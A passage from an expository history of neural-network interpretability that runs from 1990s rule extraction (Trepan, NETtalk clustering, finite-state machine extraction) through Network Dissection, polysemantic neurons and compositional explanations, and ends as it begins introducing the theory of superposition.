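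They tested the program on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks had up to 40 hidden units. All percentages in the table except those in the last column are for test cases not used to train the networks or the trees.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in Trepan's tree | Network errors that the tree repeats |
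|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than those that C4.5 learned directly from the data, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate than trees from ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of test as Trepan but learns from the original examples, so the form of the tests does not explain the improvement. Trepan probably did better because it learned from the network's answers, which gave it more cases and a pattern the network had already smoothed.

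Trepan's trees were also small. For protein coding, C4.5's tree had 155 tests and Trepan's had 10. Each of Trepan's tests could list several conditions, but its tree still had fewer conditions in total, 36 compared with 155 for C4.5. For heart disease and promoters, Trepan's trees had somewhat more conditions than C4.5's.

The last column can be calculated from the others. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. For promoters they disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is right 3.0 percentage points more often, so the tree must be right and the network wrong on (14.3 − 3.0)/2, or about 5.7%, of all cases. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeats only about 40% of the network's errors. Someone who used this tree to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them. For heart disease the tree would be a much better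 guide.

In the thesis, Craven also applied Trepan to groups of networks, to a network that controls elevators, and to an exchange-rate network that Weigend supplied. Because Trepan needs only a system's outputs, it can also describe other opaque systems, such as programs that classify a case by comparing it with the most similar stored examples.

### What the network's behaviour leaves open

Both methods made it possible to explain networks whose hidden units have no individual meanings, because the conditions in their rules and trees refer to inputs, which already have names. Neither method requires special training. A rule that passes Thrun's test holds for every input it covers, including inputs unlike any in the training data. A Trepan tree covers every possible case, but its fidelity is measured as an average and may be much lower for unusual cases.

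Neither description explains how the network reaches its answers. If two networks always give the same answers, Trepan will produce the same tree for both, given the same training data and random choices. Any rule that Thrun's method proves for one network is also true of the other. Caruana and colleagues likewise counted two networks as having learned the same model if they made the same predictions, even though they represented it differently. Ignoring that difference is reasonable for a user who only needs to predict the network's answers.

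Such a description omits what the hidden units represent. The two constructed networks for MONK-1 both accept exactly the robots whose head and body have the same shape or whose jacket is red, but one has four readable hidden units and the other has three that each mix shape and colour.

Suppose one hidden unit fails and stays off. If it is the "both square" unit in the four-unit network, the network wrongly rejects the 36 robots with two square parts and no red jacket. If it is H₁, the unit in the three-unit network that responds to square shapes, the network wrongly accepts the 144 robots with one square part, one part of another shape and no red jacket. The rule "same shape or red jacket" was true of both networks before the failure, but we can't predict either result from it.

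## Looking for concepts in patterns across hidden units, 1987 to 1997

While Thrun and Craven left hidden units out of their rules, other researchers kept studying the hidden layer. They stopped expecting each unit to have a meaning and looked for concepts in the activity of all the hidden units together. Many of them worked in psychology, linguistics or neuroscience and wanted to know how a network represents what it has learned.

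### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

The NETtalk pronunciation task is named after a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave the network seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights and thresholds. The output units represented stress and features of speech such as the position of the tongue.

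After training on 1,000 common words, the network got 95% of the sounds right. About 20% of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and most of the rest were nearly inactive. A few units had an obvious meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared whole patterns. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced like "k", they averaged each hidden unit's activation over all the cases. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A program then joined the two closest lists into a group and kept joining the closest groups until only one was left. This procedure, called hierarchical clustering, produces a tree in which similar patterns share a branch.

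The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It then divided the vowels by letter and grouped the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the trees were nearly the same. Unit-by-unit rules for these networks would therefore have differed even where the networks had learned the same distinctions.

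The output coding may have produced part of this result, because training required different speech features for vowels and consonants. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this possible cause by giving each sound its own output unit. The hidden patterns for 48 sounds still split into vowels and consonants, with two exceptions. But the finer divisions were roughly reversed, with vowels now grouped by tongue position and consonants by the letters that usually spell them. The two analyses used different outputs, averages and distance measures, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

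Rosenberg also reduced the patterns for ten vowels to three factors, which appeared to represent low, back and front tongue positions. A weighted sum of a vowel's scores on these factors predicted its textbook tongue height with a correlation of 0.96, and another weighted sum was equally good at predicting how far forward the tongue is. Each sum therefore explained about 92% of the variation, whereas three random factors would explain about a third of it for ten vowels. Rosenberg then found that much of this structure was already present in English vowel spelling. The hidden patterns reflected a real regularity of English, but a simpler analysis of the spelling could also have revealed it.

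This kind of cluster analysis starts from categories that people already have. In the earlier toy network, h₁ and h₂ mix the concepts a and b. Their average activations are (M/2, −M/2) when b is true and (−M/2, M/2) when b is false. The line between these two points runs along the axis for b, but someone had to sort the cases by b to find it.

### Contributions instead of activations

A hidden unit may vary a lot without affecting the output much, because its outgoing weight is small. In 1989 Sanger proposed contribution analysis, which takes the weight into account. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain the method and extend it. For input case i, hidden unit j and output unit k, the contribution is

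cᵢⱼₖ = wⱼₖ aᵢⱼ (2tᵢₖ − 1)

where wⱼₖ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, aᵢⱼ is the hidden unit's activation, and tᵢₖ is the correct output, 0 or 1. The last factor is 1 when the correct output is 1, and −1 when it is 0. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the right answer.

The contributions form a three-way table of cases, hidden units and output units. Sanger took slices of this table and found the principal components of each. The slice for one output unit shows which hidden units work together to drive it, and the slice for one hidden unit shows which output units it contributes to. Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk.

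Suppose hidden unit A ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and has an outgoing weight of 0.5, while hidden unit B ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and has an outgoing weight of 5. Unit A can change the output's net input by at most 0.4, and unit B can change it by up to 1. If the two vary independently, the first principal component of the raw activations is unit A, because its range is wider. The first principal component of the contributions, ignoring the target sign, is unit B, because its effect on the net input is larger.

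Shultz and Elman applied the idea to networks that add hidden units during training and also connect the inputs directly to the outputs. They included the contributions of the inputs because hidden activations alone do not fully describe such networks. However, they calculated components from correlations, which rescale every column of the table to the same spread. Multiplying a column by a fixed weight can then change only its sign, so the size of the weight has no effect. An analysis has to use covariances to keep the advantage in the example.

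Three of Shultz and Elman's networks learned to add two numbers and report whether the sum was greater than, less than or equal to a third. In all three, one principal component separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in the middle, and another separated "equal" from the other two answers.

The signs alone could produce these components. The correct outputs were on and off for "greater", off and on for "less", and both on for "equal". A bias unit's activation is always 1, so it carries no information about the numbers. If its weights were also 1, its contributions for the three answers would be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Before any rotation of the axes, the principal components of these contributions are the difference and the sum of the two values in each pair. The difference is 2, −2 and 0 for the three answers, and the sum is 0, 0 and 2, which is the pattern Shultz and Elman found.

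Shultz and Elman acknowledged that a network has no access to the targets when it represents a problem. They also acknowledged that including the targets' signs in the analysis had obscured the network's solution to another task, separating two interlocking spirals. In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) then analysed contributions without those signs.

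### Elman's components of a grammar

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, analysed a recurrent network that predicted the next word in a sentence. Its 70 hidden units received their own previous activations along with each new word, so their activity could carry information from earlier in the sentence. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with singular and plural nouns, verbs that did or did not take an object, and relative clauses such as "who boys chase".

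Elman expected the important dimensions of a distributed representation to "cut across, to some degree, the dimensions picked out by the hidden units". He recorded the hidden activations as the network processed training sentences and found their principal components. He then tracked the activations along individual components as the network read new sentences word by word.

| Component | What it tracked |
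|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the main subject was singular or plural |
| 4 | Whether the word was a noun or a verb |
| 1 and 3 together | Whether a noun was a subject or an object, and whether a verb took an object |
| 1 and 11 together | The position in a clause and how deeply the clause was embedded |

Component 2 kept track of whether the first noun was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The network had to retain this information through an identical relative clause to predict the right form of the main verb. The hidden-unit patterns for the two sentences differed on component 2 until the main verb and then converged, because the noun's number no longer mattered.

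This variable is readable even though no single hidden unit needed to represent it. However, Elman chose the components by inspecting plots for a few sentences, and did not test whether changing the activity along component 2 would make the network predict the wrong verb. The plots show that the information was present, but they are weaker evidence that the network used this direction.

### What principal components can miss

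Finding principal components is a change of coordinates of the kind Smolensky had described, but the data choose the axes. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first component is the direction v of length 1 that maximises

vᵀCv

which is the variance along v. Each later component maximises the remaining variance while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Concepts need not lie along perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer of two units represents one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and their strengths x and y vary independently with equal variance. The principal components are then proportional to x + y and x − y. They account for 80% and 20% of the variance, and each mixes the two concepts equally. If the directions were perpendicular, the principal components would still not identify the concepts, because the variance would be the same in every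 direction, as in the toy network.

The variance of a principal component is a poor guide to the importance of the concepts it represents. A concept that adds 1 along its direction when present and 0 when absent has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of cases in which it occurs. This is 0.25 for a concept present in half of all cases and about 0.01 for one present in 1% of them. A researcher who keeps only the components with the most variance may therefore discard a rare but important concept. In Elman's network, clause depth showed up partly on the eleventh component.

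A layer cannot have more principal components than units. If it represents more concepts than it has units, some components must combine several concepts. Sparse coding, a method behind later feature dictionaries, allows more directions than dimensions and does not require the directions to be perpendicular.

Researchers knew some of these limits. Rosenberg, who wrote that principal components are typically hard to interpret, rotated them to get clearer factors, but the rotated axes were still perpendicular. Elman warned that principal component analysis is linear, while the next layer may combine the components nonlinearly. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) applied four methods to a single network, including clustering, principal components and discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known classes.

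### Rules for regions of activity

Researchers who studied recurrent networks did extract symbolic rules from patterns across hidden units, in the form of finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. The machine accepts a string of symbols if it is in a state designated as accepting after reading the last symbol.

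Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a method that Giles and colleagues had published in 1992. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and updated each hidden unit i by

Sᵢ(t + 1) = g(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t))

where g is a sigmoid curve, Sⱼ(t) is the activation of hidden unit j after t symbols, and Iₖ(t) is 1 if the next symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise. Each symbol therefore has its own set of weights for turning one pattern of hidden activity into the next.

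The extraction program divides each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals, which splits the activation space of N hidden units into qᴺ boxes. The program starts from the network's initial activations and feeds in each possible symbol. If the activations land in a new box, it creates a new state and later tries every symbol from there. If they land in a box already visited, it records only the transition. The first point to reach a box represents the whole box. The program stops when it has tried every symbol from every state.

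In Omlin and Giles's example, a network with two hidden units learned to reject any string containing three 0s in a row. Dividing each range into three gave nine boxes, of which the program visited six. A standard procedure then merges states that accept and reject exactly the same continuations. The smallest machine for this task has four states:

| State | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 | Accepts? |
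|---|---|---|---|
| No 0 at the end | One 0 | No 0 | Yes |
| One 0 at the end | Two 0s | No 0 | Yes |
| Two 0s at the end | Rejected | No 0 | Yes |
| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | No |

Each entry is an if-then rule, such as "if the string ends in two 0s and the next symbol is 0, reject it". The state in such a rule is a region of activation space, so neither hidden unit needs a meaning of its own. The boxes follow the units' axes, but this does little harm because the program can merge several boxes into one state. A person can name a state by finding out which strings the machine accepts starting from that state.

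Omlin and Giles tested the method on a randomly generated machine with ten states. For each set of example strings, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units each and extracted machines using values of q from 2 to 10. They kept only machines that classified every training string correctly. The table gives the average error on 1,000 random strings of length 100.

| Training strings | Networks | Smallest extracted machine | Other extracted machines |
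|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 700 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 300 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |
| 100 | 48.50% | 38.52% | 38.63% |

The smallest machines came from the coarsest division that fitted the training strings, and they made fewer errors than the networks. A network's activations drift as a string gets longer and may end up in the wrong region, while a machine's states stay fixed. As with Towell and Shavlik's rules, extraction removed some of the network's mistakes, so the machine describes the grammar better than it describes the network's behavior on long strings.

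Other groups obtained similar results. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) showed that a recurrent network trained on strings from a finite-state grammar can learn to recognise them perfectly. Elman notes that the network kept traces of how it had reached a state, although the task did not require this. *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) demonstrated another way to extract a finite-state machine. These tasks all suited the method because a finite-state machine could solve them exactly.

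### Single units that could be read

Some researchers still found meaning in individual units. Baron describes a network by Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) that used sonar echoes to distinguish metal cylinders from rocks. Its inputs were the strength of the echo at different frequencies, and it had three hidden units. Weights at the highest and lowest frequencies were negative, so the wide-band echo typical of a cylinder turned the units off, while the narrow-band echo typical of a rock turned them on. Each unit favoured a different central frequency, and even a weak response from one unit made the network answer "rock".

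These units act as filters that an engineer can recognise. But the network also classified some wide-band rock echoes correctly by using the exact positions of peaks and gaps in the signal, which the simple description leaves out. Baron also describes a network that learned opening bids in bridge. One of its hidden units tracked the number of points in a hand, and others tracked the number of cards in each suit. Bochereau and Bourgine, who built the network, used these meanings to extract rules for bidding.

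Berkeley and colleagues made a broader case for interpreting single units in 1995, using a network that had to identify the type of each of 576 short logical arguments and decide whether it was valid. Its ten hidden units were "value units", which respond most strongly when their net input is near a particular value. Berkeley explains in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* that the researchers plotted each unit's activation for all 576 arguments and found that the points often fell into separate bands. They then listed the input features shared by every argument in a band.

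Unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each:

| Average activation | Connective in every argument |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Or |
| 0.11 | If … then |
| 0.82 | Not both … and |

The unit's activation clearly indicated the connective, but an on-or-off rule with a cut-off at 0.5 would not have distinguished "or" from "if … then". Berkeley notes that this unit was not typical. In unit 3, for example, 456 of the arguments fell into a band with no shared features, and the other bands depended on several relations at once.

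The network's closest equivalent to a rule of logic was also a pattern across units. Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The features these arguments shared nearly matched the conditions in the textbook rule. The one substantial difference was that the network did not check whether B was negated in only one of the two places it appeared, which its limited set of examples never required.

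Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, used the same method to obtain complete rules for a feedforward network. Their network had four hidden value units and classified all 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms correctly as edible or not. Four combinations of bands covered every edible mushroom. One combination, with all four units in their lowest band, covered 4,064 of them, and the other three covered 48 each. One of these shorter rules was

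- edible ← unit 0 in band D ∧ unit 1 in band A ∧ unit 2 in band K ∧ unit 3 in band A

Band K of unit 2 contained both edible and poisonous mushrooms, so the rule also needed unit 0. Some bands were simple to describe. In two bands of unit 1, for example, every mushroom had a foul smell. But one band of unit 2 took more than a dozen properties and conditional statements to describe. Such a list describes what the mushrooms in a band have in common, but mushrooms outside the band may fit it too, so it can't simply replace the band in a rule.

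Dawson and Medler also report that the 1995 study did not find such banding to be typical of ordinary logistic units. The results therefore show that some networks have readable units, but not necessarily the networks people were already using. Berkeley took the bands as evidence that connectionist networks may be symbolic systems. Piercey and Dawson called this conclusion premature, although Dawson had taken part in the original study.

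### Why few of these patterns became rules

Rules over patterns were possible in principle. In the toy network, the rule s > 0, where s is a pattern strength, gives the concept a exactly. But most of the pattern analyses stopped at a tree or a plot. To turn a component into a rule, a researcher would also have had to choose a cut-off, name each side of it, and show how the component affects the output. Because of the squashing function, a rule about how components affect one another would usually have been approximate.

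The method that worked for recurrent networks doesn't transfer easily to feedforward networks either. It groups patterns of activity by what the network does with the symbols that come next, but in a feedforward network a hidden pattern leads only to an answer. Merging all the patterns with the same consequences would therefore leave one group for each answer and remove every intermediate concept. In the constructed MONK-1 network, for example, it would leave only "in the class" and "not in the class", and lose "shapes match" and "jacket red".

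The researchers also had different aims. Elman wanted to know whether a network could represent grammatical structure, and thought that analysing networks might lead to rules in a new notation, very different from if-then rules. Rule extractors wanted statements that a physician or engineer could use immediately. Craven covered finite-state machines and hidden-unit analysis in a late chapter on additional related work, separate from the section on rule extraction, and Baron's survey also gave finite-state machines their own section.

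## The same problem in deep vision networks, 2013 to 2020

By 2012, networks that recognised photographs had thousands of units in several layers. Researchers again wanted to know whether a single unit meant anything, but they now studied the images that activated it and rarely wrote rules. They also compared single units with other directions in the same layer, which earlier work on rule extraction had not done.

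Most of these networks are convolutional. A unit in a convolutional layer, also called a filter or channel, applies the same weights at every position in an image. It therefore produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the pattern it detects occurs. Most units use the ReLU function instead of the logistic curve. ReLU leaves a positive net input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

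### Random directions that looked meaningful

People often interpreted a unit by looking at the images that excited it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned this practice. If φ(x) lists a layer's activations for image x, the image that most excites unit i is the one that maximises

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ has a 1 for unit i and a 0 for every other unit. The brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added, which here gives the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, so that they were maximising a randomly weighted sum of all the units.

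Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a network that read handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, using images held out from training. The digits that most strongly activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that the units' own axes were no better than random ones for inspecting a layer. This goes further than Thrun or Craven did, since it would make a rule about one unit no more informative than a rule about an arbitrary mixture of units.

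The evidence was informal, since Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye that the images in each row belonged together and did not report how many units or directions passed this test. They also acknowledged that looking at the images that most strongly activate a unit or direction does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts such as colours, materials, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the program found the activation that the unit exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and counted the unit as "on" above that level. It then compared the "on" regions with the regions for each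 concept:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

IoU, or "intersection over union", is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, because if the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, a score of 0.04 means they share just under 8% of that area.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether the units' axes matched concepts better than other directions did. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and rotated the axes at random so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if most directions were meaningful. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

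The rotation removed no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed in a longer article, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that a network could also learn from rotated activations. They retrained the later layers of an AlexNet and reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. As with the two toy networks that gave identical outputs, accuracy did not show which version had readable units.

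The labels were imperfect. In the last convolutional layer, human raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. Zhou and colleagues also noted that the method misses concepts absent from Broden and concepts that a group of units represents jointly. The method gives each unit only its best label, which can hide a second meaning. For example, one unit they illustrate responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

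### How both results can hold

The two studies examined different parts of each direction's behaviour. Suppose a layer has one unit for cats and one for cars, and a set of 10,000 images includes 100 with a cat and 100 others with a car. Each unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the images that show its own concept, and are 0 on the rest. Now consider the direction

0.6 × cat + 0.8 × car

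No cat image can score above 0.6, but 25 of the car images do. The top ten images therefore all show cars, and the direction looks like a car detector. The top 50 images, or 0.5% of the set, include 36 cars and 14 cats. If we count whole images instead of areas, the overlap with "car" is 36/(100 + 14), or 0.32, compared with 50/100, or 0.5, for the car unit.

Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads, but its score over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did.

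Later work on a language model explained why top examples are weak evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed annotators the ten sentences that scored highest in a given direction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have similar activations, and sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, so the top sentences look related whether or not the direction matters to the network. The top-scoring sentences from a different collection of text may lie in another region of activation space and suggest a different meaning for the same direction.

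### Why the units' own axes can be special

Smolensky had shown that a rotation makes no difference to a linear network, but a nonlinear function such as ReLU, applied to each unit's net input, singles out the units' axes. Suppose two units have net inputs of 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and a rotation by 45 degrees then gives (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, it gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A layer of ReLU units on rotated axes would therefore compute something different.

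*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the general result that the only invertible linear changes that can be made before or after ReLU with the same effect are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. These are also the only changes that map each unit's positive axis onto some unit's positive axis. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that sigmoid units, the kind that rule extractors usually studied, similarly allow only reordering and rescaling.

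This can make training favour the units' axes. ReLU sets everything below a cut-off to zero, which can remove weak interference when a concept has its own unit, but may distort a concept spread over several units because each part is cut separately. Even so, the units' axes need not be meaningful. The constructed MONK-1 network applied its functions unit by unit and still mixed shape with colour in every hidden unit.

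Bau and colleagues also found far fewer matched concepts in a network trained with batch normalization, a technique that gives every unit's activations a common mean and spread. That network's accuracy was 50.5%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 50.0%. The researchers suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but did not test this.

### Concepts that need several filters

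Single units may match concepts better than random directions do and still not be the best directions available. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used Broden's labels to find a better direction for each concept. To mark the pixels that belong to a concept, their program learned one weight for each filter in a layer and calculated

M = σ(Σₖ wₖ zₖ)

Here zₖ is 1 where filter k is above its cut-off and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the logistic function. A pixel belongs to the concept if M is above 0.5. For a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, they used each filter's average activation instead of a cut-off.

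In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts on the first task and 88.1% on the second. These figures come from images held out from training, so they don't reflect the closer fit to training images that a combination gets from having more weights to adjust. Most of the concepts on which the combination did worse had very few training examples or involved very small objects.

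Performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. A single filter also failed to respond strongly to many ordinary examples of a concept. In many images of dogs, even the best filter's response did not overlap the dog at all.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts shared filters. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for marking the pixels of at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable because this task had more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer. Shared filters can also have a clear meaning. One in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it could help represent all three animals without mixing unrelated ideas.

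Fong and Vedaldi made a counting argument for distributed representation. A network may need far more concepts to interpret a complex scene than a layer has filters, so at least some concepts must use combinations of filters. Researchers working on rule extraction in the 1990s had not mentioned that concepts might outnumber units. This possibility later became the starting point for the theory of superposition.

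Their method is limited because someone must supply the labels, as in the cluster analyses of NETtalk, and because the network may not use a direction even if that direction detects a concept.

### Polysemantic neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to explain a vision network called InceptionV1 through its neurons and the weights between them. This resembles decompositional rule extraction, although they described the connections in words and pictures instead of if-then rules. One neuron, for example, detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. After thousands of hours of this work, they believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions in the space of neuron activations, were understandable.

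Olah and colleagues found that some neurons, which they called polysemantic, responded to several unrelated things. A neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an image to increase a neuron's activation, to rule out a subtle property shared by all three. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common pattern.

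A neuron can respond to several cases without being polysemantic if one ordinary phrase covers them all, which is not true of the three things that excite 4e:55. Another neuron in the same network responded to dog heads facing left or right. A rule for it would contain an "or", but "dog head" describes both cases.

Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection could involve 25 pairs of meanings, and a reader cannot consider any pair separately. Extracted rules have the same problem when they refer to hidden units that each have several meanings.

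Olah and colleagues also used the network's weights to trace how one mixture arose. The car detector responded only to cars, but the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

### Logical rules for single neurons

A few months later, Mu and Andreas (2020) revived rules for individual units in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describing each neuron with a logical formula. They searched for a combination of labelled concepts whose regions matched the places where the neuron was on, using the same 0.5% cut-off and IoU score as Network Dissection. The 1990s extractors had instead derived their rules from each neuron's incoming weights.

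Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that classified scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. Joining concepts with "or", "and" or "and not" gives about 12 billion formulas with three concepts, so they used a shortcut called beam search. The program kept the ten best formulas, tried adding every concept to each, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the formulas reached a set length. Beam search may miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that always finds it.

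Longer formulas fitted better, and the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. For unit 106, the best single label, "bullring", scored 0.05. A ten-term formula scored 0.17 and covered pitches, baseball fields, and tennis and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The neuron evidently responded to sports grounds in general, which was not clear from the single label.

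These scores seem very low beside the fidelity figures of the 1990s, but fidelity would be misleading here because each neuron is on at only 0.5% of positions. The rule "this neuron is never on" would agree with the neuron 99.5% of the time but have an IoU of zero.

The table gives four of their neurons, with the IoU scores in brackets.

| Neuron | Best single concept | Formula with three concepts | What the neuron appeared to detect |
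|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard or orchard or corn field (0.127) | Fields of plants |
| 25 | corridor (0.067) | corridor or sauna or elevator (0.083) | Empty corridors |
| 12 | dining room (0.042) | (dining room and table) or fire escape (0.072) | Unrelated things |
| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase or fire station or book (0.098) | Unrelated things |

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. Fifty of the other 88 had formulas made of related words, like neuron 7. Another 28 had formulas made of unrelated words but responded to things that looked alike. One of these, described as "cradle or bus or fire escape", detected vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. The last ten each detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water or river) and not blue".

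A long list joined by "or" can therefore mean either that a neuron mixes concepts or that the vocabulary lacks a word for a single concept. The formulas for neurons 7 and 21 have almost the same form, and only someone who knows what the words mean, or looks at the images, can tell that one describes a single idea. The MONK-1 rules had the same ambiguity.

The scoring also explains why the formulas pick up weak associations. Suppose a formula has a score of 0.05. Adding another concept with "or" improves the score if, within the area the concept adds, the neuron is on at more than one position for every 20 where it is off. That is nearly ten times the neuron's usual rate, so the association is probably real. But the neuron may be off in about 95% of the added area, so "or fire station" does not mean the neuron reliably detects fire stations.

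The cut-off also limits these formulas to describing a neuron's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco extended the method in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) by writing separate formulas for several ranges of activation. Berkeley and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 1995, when they described each band of a unit's activity.

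Even so, a mixed neuron's formula could be useful for finding inputs that fooled the network. One neuron that contributed to the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". They also fooled a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responded to "nobody" and favoured the answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that the new sentence contradicted one about three women preparing a meal.

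The scene network tended to be more accurate when its better-described neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network tended to be less accurate (−0.60), because its best-described neurons often relied on crude cues such as a single word.

Mu and Andreas acknowledged that explaining neurons one at a time cannot reveal concepts distributed across several. They left open whether their formulas could replace the neurons and turn the network into a simple classifier built from concept detectors. That would be the joining step of decompositional extraction. The formulas' average score was about 0.1, so replacing the neurons with them would probably lose much of what the neurons do.

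### No references to the earlier work

None of the main studies from 2013 to 2020 cites the rule-extraction research of the 1990s or the 1986 chapter that defined distributed representations. Szegedy and colleagues list 13 references, Network Dissection 43, Net2Vec 25, Zoom In 44, and Mu and Andreas 41. Zoom In's oldest reference on artificial neural networks dates from 2009. Mu and Andreas's oldest reference is a 2009 survey of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, to which they compare their search.

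These researchers may still have known the earlier work, but a reader following their references would not have found Craven's warning about single units or the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted.

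## More concepts than units: the theory of superposition from 2022

By 2020, researchers had reasons to think that a layer might represent more concepts than it has units. Fong and Vedaldi had argued that a complex scene may involve more concepts than a layer has filters, and Olah and colleagues had traced how a vision network spread its signal for cars over neurons that mainly detected dogs. A theory published in 2022 describes when training should produce such sharing. It calls the sharing "superposition" in the modern sense, which differs from van Gelder's and means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

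### Three features in two hidden units

A small example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* has three features and two hidden units. Each feature is 0 when absent and positive when present. The hidden units have no squashing function, so their activations can be negative:

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

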